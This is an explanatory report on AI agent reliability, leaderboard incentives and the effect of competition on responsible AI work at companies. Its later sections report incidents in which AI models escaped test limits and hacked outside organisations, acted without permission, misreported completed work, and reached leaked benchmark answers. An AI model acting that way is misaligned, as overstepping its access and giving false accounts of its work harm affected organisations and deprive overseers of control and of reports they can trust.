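The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. It ran each task five times. It also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

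*AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) cites the February draft of Rabanser and colleagues' paper as showing that reliability rose half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and a seventh as fast on the other. Kahn gives the slower rate for customer service. But Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, and barely any on GAIA, so the article probably swapped the two rates.

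Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the corrected scores of all 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks. The table below uses these scores to compare the five least accurate agents with the five most accurate.

| Measure | Five least accurate agents | Five most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
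| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Same order of steps | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Coping with reworded instructions | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Coping with tool failures | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Obeying rules | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Calibration improved most. The accurate agents estimate their overall success rate much better, but they are only slightly better at predicting which tasks they will fail. On GAIA, newer models mostly got worse at this. Newer models break fewer rules, although incorrect charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Nearly all the agents already handled tool failures well, so developers had little room to improve this.

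The sevenfold difference in yearly gains overstates how far reliability lags, because reliability scores start high. The least accurate agent solved only 17% of the tasks but scored 0.69 for reliability, partly because it failed the same tasks repeatedly. Comparing how far each score is from perfect is fairer. Between the two groups in the table, the failure rate fell by about 66% and the shortfall in reliability by about 44%, so reliability still lags.

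The three companies' models had similar overall scores, which Rabanser and colleagues read as an industry-wide plateau. Claude models were the best calibrated. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that helped to show which answers to trust, and only modestly. Differences between tasks could be larger than differences between companies. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model scored 0.89 for reliability on one benchmark and 0.79 on GAIA. Another agent on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA scored 0.82 for reliability, although it answered only 26% of the questions correctly, against 63% for GPT-5.5.

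Some of the apparent progress in accuracy may come from leaked answers. While auditing its tests, the team found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a stored file, and that some went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team closed these loopholes for the final paper, but where other testers have not, leaked answers would raise accuracy and exaggerate the gap. The study is also small, covering two benchmarks with one set of supporting software for each, and it relies on a language model to judge safety.

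### Scores that reward guessing

Developers may neglect reliability because common scoring rules give them no reason to improve it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

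Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. If it responds "I don't know" to those 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, it scores 76 on average, but it also gives about 24 wrong answers. The guessing model ranks higher, although many users would be better off with one that responds "I don't know".

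Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still rate such an answer below a fair one that contains made-up details. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A wrong answer loses one point if t is 50% and nine points if t is 90%. At 50%, the guessing model can expect 70 + 6 − 24 = 52 points, and the model that admits ignorance still gets 70. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

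A developer that trained its model to admit ignorance would fall behind its rivals on today's leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, which developers could ignore. The leaderboards create the same incentive as the speed bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the builder.

Scoring rules are only one cause of such errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model will make some errors after its initial training even if every statement in the training text is true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers then have little incentive to stop the guessing in later training. Their argument is theoretical and does not rest on experiments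 with models trained under different scoring rules. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which may prefer to blame shared benchmarks rather than developers.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers to their question and lets them vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the organisers had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 and Google tested 10 in early 2025, while no university laboratory tested any.

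Publishing only the best-scoring version of a model raises a company's score even if all the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. This can happen on any leaderboard that lets entrants hide their weaker attempts, including forecasting leaderboards.

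A company can gain more when its versions differ. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their figures conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in their detailed account.

Each extra version also collects more user questions that a company can use for training. Singh and colleagues tested how much this might help by training a model further on a mixture of examples. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on an Arena-like test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

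Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they began the study after the Arena showed their model to users less often than rival commercial models. Even so, the study documents what companies did to rank higher, which makes it better evidence of competitive pressure than an argument about incentives. It does not show that companies neglected reliability as a result. A high Arena score is still poor evidence of reliability, because a voter who sees one answer from each model cannot tell whether either would give the same answer again.

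### Where the gap stands now

The newest models the Princeton team has tested, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors. Reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. As of late November 2026, the tracker had no results for the stronger models companies have released since, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed.

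Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* describes a separate test of 18 models on routine business tasks. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so it benefits when tests reveal weaknesses. A model got credit for a task only if it solved it on all five attempts. The best model, GPT-5.5, did so on 52% of the tasks, and the best downloadable model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 33%. Even under the most lenient scoring, GPT-5.5 reached only about 60%, which suggests that it failed mostly on tasks it could not do at all, and that its main weakness on this test was capability rather than consistency.

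*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, warns that rising benchmark scores do not prove that developers have fixed the failures, and that the field may still be improving even though some failures remain.

### Difficulty, demand and competition

Reliability may be harder to improve than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that large models were often less consistent than small ones, probably because they have more ways to solve a task. Greater ability can therefore reduce consistency even if a developer cares about both. Some inconsistency is also useful, as in a brainstorming tool that needs to produce varied ideas. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds that a system designed to perform well in the worst case can benefit from choosing some actions at random, which makes it less consistent.

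Reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. In *New Paper*, a summary of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that agents would be fully reliable within three years if the trend in their February results continued in a straight line. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They think agents that work unsupervised where mistakes are serious need at least 99.9% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering.

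Customers already press for reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Fortune (2025) cites a report by the market research firm CB Insights in which nearly half of customers using AI agents named reliability as a problem, more than any other problem. The problem grows with the length of a task. In the same article, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, compares an agent's errors to compound interest. An agent with a 1% chance of error at each step would complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. Fortune (2026) reported in July that agents for unsupervised office work still behaved in ways their developers did not expect, and that some appeared to lie about what they had done.

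Some buyers may soon be able to set precise reliability requirements. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (October 2026) recommends repeated tests using the Princeton team's measures. Testers would set minimum scores in advance and would not average the results into a single number, which could hide a weakness. If banks bought only agents that met these minimums, competition for their business would push reliability up. The pressure to improve reliability is weaker where a person checks the work. Programmers have widely adopted coding assistants despite their mistakes because they can reject bad suggestions. A company that sells mainly to such customers may put accuracy first because that is what they want.

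The improvement in calibration is also evidence that developers have not simply neglected reliability, since most leaderboards do not reward calibration. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for it deliberately, but cannot confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret. They also cannot tell whether consistency and discrimination have improved so little because these are harder to train or because developers have not tried to improve them.

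These tests measure results, not effort, so they cannot show whether competition crowds out work on reliability. A company could spend heavily on consistency and fail, or improve calibration cheaply. Similar scores at three rival companies could come from shared commercial pressure or from a shared technical problem. Testing models from universities and non-profits would help only if those models were about as capable as the companies' models, and few are.

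Changing the scoring rules would be a more practical test. In March 2026, Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* asked NIST to recommend that testers repeat each task and report reliability alongside accuracy. If major leaderboards did this and consistency improved quickly, the old scoring rules would be a likely cause of the neglect. If consistency stayed flat even though improving it would raise a company's ranking, technical difficulty would be the better explanation.

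## What practitioners report about their work

People who work at AI companies can describe how staff and time are divided, which tests of finished models cannot show. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed them for years, mostly about responsible AI work, meaning companies' internal work on fairness, transparency, safety, privacy and accountability. Most practitioners say these goals get less effort than they need. Many also blame haste and the pursuit of profit, but that doesn't establish competition as the cause, because a company without rivals may want quick profits too.

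### A review of 161 studies

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) review much of this research in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies that involved people working in industry, and read all 161 without generative AI. The two oldest studies date from 2019, and the search ended in August 2025.

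Most of the evidence is self-reported. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 studies used surveys, with an average of about 200. Another 26 used workshops. Only three studies observed people at work, and only two included a controlled experiment.

The participants are also mostly Western. By one count in the review, 130 of the studies included people in the United States, 62 in the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe, and only nine in Asia. Elsewhere the review gives a lower American share, 38%, but Western countries dominate on either figure. This limits the conclusions about causes that the research can support, because attitudes seem to differ between countries. In one comparison, American technology workers worried that big data would deepen racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers expected it to narrow income gaps between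 regions.

More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This count shows how common the complaint is, but not how much work is left undone. Deng and colleagues also count more than 120 studies in which practitioners lacked the training or expertise to do the work well. At least 80 studies must report both problems, so most of the studies that mention low priority also report a lack of training or expertise, which could explain the neglect too.

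Lack of training leads to mistakes. Some practitioners tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although other details, such as occupation, can reveal much of the same information. Others ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked results that made the model look fair. More time would not have corrected these mistakes. But lack of time and lack of training overlap as explanations, since a company that cared more about fairness could pay for the training.

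### How the work loses out

Staffing is one of practitioners' most common complaints. Responsible AI teams are short of designers, policy specialists and people who deal with users, and the staff they do have often lack job security. Companies assign software engineers to the main model first, leaving few to test for bias or make models easier to understand. Even senior staff responsible for this work often spend their hiring budgets on product development.

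Fairness testers have little time because product teams usually set the schedule and the budget. If a team gives them a speech recognition program on Wednesday and plans to launch it on Friday, they may be able to compare error rates for men and women, but not for dozens of regional accents. Practitioners in several studies described superficial checks like this and said they could have tested more thoroughly with more time. Managers also resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

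Under these conditions, testing and documentation can become box-ticking, with staff filling in the required forms but nobody changing the product. Some worry that their own work has become "ethics washing", which makes a company look responsible without altering what it does. Many lose motivation, and some of their colleagues choose projects with better resources. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*. One described how staff adapt: "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." Another pointed out that an engineer who falls out with a manager can change teams, but a company often has only one responsible AI team, so its staff leave the company and take their knowledge with them.

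Engineers outside these teams describe similar pressure on reliability. In 2024, CNBC interviewed AI workers at large technology companies, most of them anonymously, for NBC San Diego's *AI engineers report burnout, rushed rollouts*. An Amazon engineer described writing thousands of lines of code without testing it, and said colleagues sometimes phoned one another at night to fix what had broken. The engineer had also worked through a weekend to meet a 6 a.m. Monday deadline for a project the company then shelved. Workers at Google and Microsoft linked the rush to a fear inside their companies of falling behind competitors. These accounts address rivalry more directly than most of the academic research does, but they come from people who agreed to talk to a reporter about a problem.

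Start-ups have more trouble doing fairness and interpretability work than large companies, which can at least afford a dedicated team. One study in the review by Deng and colleagues found that people in small businesses recognised the value of checking for bias and explaining models, but could do little of either while struggling to survive. An interviewee at a small hiring-technology company told Wang, Datta and Dickerson that a start-up has more freedom to pursue social goals when it is not raising money, because it has fewer investors to please. That interviewee and one other also thought non-profits offered better conditions for this work than businesses.

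Both remarks fit the idea that competition for investment crowds out responsible AI work. But start-ups have less money and fewer staff than large companies, so they would struggle to do this work even without rivals. Some of the same interviewees said their companies had more to spend on responsible AI when the economy was good and cut back during hiring freezes. A company could therefore shrink its fairness team in a downturn even if competition had not changed.

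### What has improved

Deng and colleagues record substantial improvements. Between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work raised no ethical problems. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), every interviewee agreed that ethics was useful, but all of them said their development practices did not take it into account. One researcher interviewed 26 developers in 2020 and again in 2023, when they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. This is better evidence than comparing surveys of different people, because the shift cannot come from a change in the sample.

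Fairness testing used to depend on individual enthusiasts. Developers came across bias by chance or discussed it informally, and companies often acted only after a public complaint. Since 2023, many practitioners have described established testing procedures, and some teams now look for bias in the training data while they are still planning a system. Work on explanations has changed similarly. In a 2020 study, 22 practitioners were mostly inventing their own methods. By 2025, German practitioners reported formal requirements from regulators, customers and their own companies' policies.

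Software has made the work easier. Before 2022, few study participants knew of the free packages for measuring bias, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, but practitioners now use them to audit products. They also use SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's result, and adapt these tools to suit the people who will read the explanations. SHAP and LIME explain a model from outside, so their wider use does not mean companies are building more interpretable models. Data scientists have trusted the tools' charts too much and used them to explain away suspicious results.

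Many companies have also replaced voluntary principles with compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees, and have created jobs for responsible AI engineers, designers and policy analysts. Some count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. More companies ask users to help find faults, though usually after the main features are settled. Some have raised pay or offered mental health support for the people who label their data.

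Much of this progress came after late 2022, when the release of ChatGPT intensified competition between AI companies. Responsible AI work grew despite this competition, though companies might have done even more without it. Part of the apparent progress may come from a change in who takes part in the research. Once companies create responsible AI jobs, researchers can recruit the people who hold them, and those people describe more formal procedures than general software developers would.

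Formal procedures can also have little effect. Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found that companies listed fairness testing as a requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. This resembles the "ethics suppression" that Frimpong describes, based on company documents.

### What persuades managers

Regulation is among the strongest arguments practitioners can use, because it makes fairness or transparency a condition of doing business. Even the prospect of a law can lead a company to write policies and hire staff. One interviewee in finance told Wang, Datta and Dickerson that the company already followed stricter rules than the law required, in case the law changed. But five of the 16 interviewees described cases where regulation, or a misunderstanding of it, had hindered this work. Privacy law may stop a company from recording people's race or sex, for example,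 which makes it hard to measure whether its model treats groups differently.

Fear of bad publicity came up in all 16 interviews, and six people mentioned keeping examples of other companies' public failures to show their managers. But the same fear kept one social media company from discussing its fairness work publicly, in case critics said the work was not good enough. Publicity also draws more attention to embarrassing faults than to hidden ones, as Reuel and colleagues heard in their interviews about release reports.

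Customers can be persuasive too, particularly when they make specific requests. In two of the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, work on explanations gained support inside companies once managers saw that customers wanted it. Practitioners also try to reduce the extra effort, for example by adding a fairness check when a team is already moving its system to new hardware.

Competition can also encourage responsible AI work. Seven of the people Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed said that publicity about companies mistreating or dismissing their responsible AI teams had encouraged other companies to set themselves apart. Smaller companies found this especially attractive, because they could not match the largest companies' spending on computing power but could try to be more trustworthy. The benefit depends on customers being able to tell which companies do this work well. One interviewee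 doubted that they could, since nobody agrees on how much is enough and a company can therefore look responsible without doing much.

Using profit to justify responsible AI carries another risk. Several studies in the review warn that companies may adopt fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or choose only the ethical practices that also suit the business. For example, a lender that tests for bias to reassure customers may stop when customers lose interest. Regulation does not depend on customers' interest, although companies can reduce compliance to paperwork too.

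### What builders and executives put first

For *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 engineers and data scientists at 15 companies in five countries and asked them to rate the importance of nine qualities in their own field from 1 to 5. Eleven gave correctness a 5 and the other four gave it a 4. Twelve rated robustness, which covers unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks, at 4 or 5, while ten rated fairness at 1 or 2. Ratings for explainability ranged from 1 to 5.

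These ratings do not show that the ten companies are wrong to neglect fairness, because some of the interviewees worked on faults in code or on video streaming, where differences between groups of people may matter little. Ratings were higher where the law applied. Two interviewees who worked on financial fraud gave explainability a 5, because a company that freezes a customer's transaction may have to justify the decision to a regulator. One of them added that the company would face legal action if women received lower credit scores than men with similar financial histories.

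Speed sometimes mattered more than accuracy because customers notice delays. One interviewee reported that more than 30% of users give up on a search that takes longer than a second. The researchers later asked 50 other practitioners whether they agreed with the main findings. They strongly agreed that legal requirements make fairness and explainability more important, with average scores of 4.24 and 4.30 out of 5, respectively. The researchers did not ask them to rank the nine qualities again.

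Surveys differ on how highly practitioners rank fairness, so no single survey can establish how much developers care about it. The review by Deng and colleagues includes four surveys that compared responsible AI goals. Practitioners put privacy first in all four, which fits the long influence of privacy law. They ranked fairness among the higher priorities in two of the surveys and among the lower ones in the other two, probably because the surveys covered different people and kinds of work.

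Some of the neglect may begin with developers' own values. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch and colleagues asked AI practitioners, a representative sample of Americans and a group of online workers to rate 12 values. On average, the practitioners rated these values as less important than the other two groups did. If engineers choose what to test based on their own values, removing competition would not change their choices much. But the practitioners were also more likely than the other groups to put fairness ahead of performance, so indifference does not fully explain the neglect either.

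Practitioners also do some of this work because it helps them. *Position* (2026), which argues for stronger foundations in research on explaining models, includes a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty wanted explanations to help them understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust, and 18 to find faults in a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. Competition should threaten this work less than fairness testing, because finding faults sooner can help engineers finish a product sooner.

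EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a February poll of 500 business leaders at American technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Of these, 85% said their company prioritized getting to market quickly and managed legal and ethical risks along the way, while 15% said it prioritized "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". These appear to have been the only two choices, so an executive whose company tested its products thoroughly, but not exhaustively, would probably have picked speed.

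The poll's other answers are harder to dismiss. The executives estimated that 52% of their departments' AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight. Half said the people in charge of AI ethics or governance could stop an important or profitable project on their own if it failed the company's standards, while 42% said those people would need the board or chief executive to step in. EY advises companies on these problems, so it gains when they look serious. Its poll also covers only large companies, not start-ups.

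### How far testimony can go

Participants in this research choose to take part, and employees who feel strongly about ethics or are unhappy at work may be more willing to talk. Wang, Datta and Dickerson found people partly through their own contacts and then asked them to suggest others, as did the team that interviewed the 15 practitioners. Some participants may soften their account because they fear their employer will identify them. Many also work on responsible AI themselves, and most specialists in a large company would like a bigger budget. The ratings from engineers who scored fairness low are useful partly because few of those engineers specialise in it.

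The 161 studies are also not all independent of one another. Researchers in this field read one another's work and may ask similar questions of people in the same professional circles. All nine researchers who wrote the review have published studies that qualified for it, and five work at Microsoft Research. The findings may still be correct, but a complaint repeated across these papers is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent.

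Most of the studies cover traditional prediction systems rather than generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier labs, where the pressure may be different. The evidence on those labs is mainly public testimony. A 2024 report commissioned by the US government described serious concern among staff (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. They wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

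Some of them, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, are much closer to decisions about pace than an ordinary engineer is, so their view of the cause deserves more weight. They also have a reason to blame rivals, because that partly excuses their own company. They were writing about the pace of AI development, not fairness.

An engineer can see a manager cancel a fairness test to meet a launch date, but cannot see whether the manager would have done the same without rivals. A practitioner who says "My company moves too fast because of competition" is therefore giving an informed opinion about a cause, not measuring its effect. The review also does not compare these practitioners with developers under less commercial pressure, because it excludes studies that cover only public-sector developers or academic researchers.

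Researchers cannot easily check practitioners' accounts against figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist. Company records could fill part of the gap. With access to them, researchers could count the tests that teams planned, shortened and cancelled in the months before and after a rival released a similar product, and check whether staff were right about the rival's effect on testing.

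## What AI companies have done under pressure

Employees see only part of how a company makes a decision, but the decision itself is often public, and the company sometimes explains how its rivals affected it. All the decisions in the table below made the news, so they cannot show how often companies rush under pressure. Companies get no headlines for quietly finishing their tests and may get none for quietly skipping them. The stated reason may also not be the real one, since a company can blame rivals to excuse a decision or leave them out to make it look principled.

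| Date | Company | Decision | Stated reason | Did it mention rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Twitter | Laid off nearly all of its ethical AI team | Heavy losses | No |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Dismissed the rest of its ethics and society team | Company-wide job cuts | Not in public |
| November 2023 | Meta | Broke up its Responsible AI team | Reorganisation around generative AI | No |
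| April 2025 | OpenAI | Gave itself permission to relax safeguards | A rival might release a high-risk system without them | Yes |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause on its own | Less careful developers would set the pace | Yes |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks | A hacking incident and a new model's hacking ability | No |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused its most advanced training and cancelled a release | A containment failure and poor test results | Only as a cost |
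| October 2026 | Moonshot, a Chinese developer | Removed cyberattack material from training data | To limit misuse | No |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed its next model and moved staff to safety work | A higher standard of safety | Only as a cost |

Companies in the table mentioned rivals in general terms when they loosened a promise or wanted to show what they had lost by being cautious, but none blamed a particular competitor.

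### Cuts to ethics teams

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half its staff a week later. The layoffs removed nearly all of a team that studied fairness in the company's algorithms and had published evidence that Twitter's automatic photo cropping favoured white people and women. Musk said the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

Microsoft's cuts are more closely linked to speed. In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that the company had dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team. The team had about 30 people in 2020, but most of them moved to other teams in October 2022. At that time, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said it was still investing in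 responsible AI work.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Meta said these employees would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Fairness specialists inside a product team may spot problems earlier, but they also answer to the managers who set the launch date.

Microsoft laid off less than 5% of its workforce and Twitter about half, but both companies cut almost their whole ethics team. That supports the weak claim, because it shows which work managers considered dispensable. It is less useful as evidence of the cause, because many technology companies were cutting jobs at the time, and a company short of money might have cut the same teams even without rivals. Only the Microsoft case includes a remark from inside the company that connects the change to haste.

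### Promises that depend on rivals

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 from OpenAI, where he had helped lead a team working on how to control future AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time, but Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He blamed the company's priorities rather than its competitors. He then joined Anthropic, so competition for staff gave him somewhere to continue the work.

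Miles Brundage, who had analysed AI racing with Askell and Hadfield in 2019, left OpenAI in October 2024. His team had advised the company on its readiness for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, and OpenAI absorbed it into other teams. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. He said he was leaving for more independence and freedom to publish. Obsolete suggests he also left at that time because OpenAI was reportedly trying to become a for-profit company as a condition of keeping $6.6 billion from investors, but Brundage did not give this reason.

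In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. One person who tested GPT-4 was given six months. The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the testing, blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that its checks for catastrophic risks were thorough. Both accounts could be true, because automated tests run quickly but tend to miss problems that nobody thought to look for.

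Four days later OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The company wrote that it may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

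The clause gives written permission for crowding out, so it is better evidence for the strong claim than a resignation letter or an anonymous complaint. But it covers only safeguards against severe harm, and it doesn't show that any of them were relaxed.

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot but decided not to release it, partly because Dario Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that Anthropic's decision probably cost it billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine in 2024, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was not clear-cut.

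Anthropic had promised not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough protections. In February 2026 it dropped the part of its policy that committed it to pause whatever other companies did. It argued that if careful developers stopped and others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Like OpenAI's clause, this change makes a company's precautions depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to accept the argument, but the events of 2022 also support it.

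### The slowdown of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the limits of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that the company had slowed down because of this incident and early evidence about a coming model, Astra. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts, on models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that moving research to more secure systems caused significant delays, and that new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

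On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Under its August rules, staff had to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

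The company also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Zeff's (2026) Wall Street Journal article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was less truthful with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission or use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release safely.

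An agent that misreports its work fails to signal its mistakes, and one that exceeds its permissions can turn a small mistake into a large one. Both are failures of reliability as Rabanser and colleagues use the term. Training a model to persist with hard tasks can make it more likely to overstep its permissions, so OpenAI also faced a trade-off. It chose reliability over a more capable product, even though it still had all its August rivals in September.

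However, customers would have noticed these faults. A business whose AI agent lies about finished work will complain or leave, so the decision fits the view that competition protects the qualities buyers can see. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements are slowing releases.

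Embarrassment and fear of regulation may explain the slowdown better than any change in competition. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at other companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company, and Google disclosed three intrusions by its Gemini model only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Staff were protesting too. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up unvested stock options when he left Anthropic in September. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* quotes him accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton left an Anthropic safety team the same week. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports that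 he wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious developers will take their place.

In October 2026 The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up part of a large gain. Few ordinary customers would choose a model by its hacking score, so the drop hurt Moonshot less commercially than a similar loss in coding or writing would have. Removing dangerous material from training data suits a model that anyone can download. Outsiders can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, as Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* explains, but restoring knowledge the model never learned takes more work.

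### Anthropic's delay, checked against Amodei's essays

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from training and related teams to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.

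The delay is partial, since Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months.

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that held for all its work, Anthropic could lose six weeks in half a year and still make as much progress in the other 20 weeks as it used to make in 40.

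Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days, and its share price had already fallen far from its peak. Investors did not visibly punish the delay, although they would be expected to if the argument about shareholder pressure is right, but a one-day rise can have many causes.

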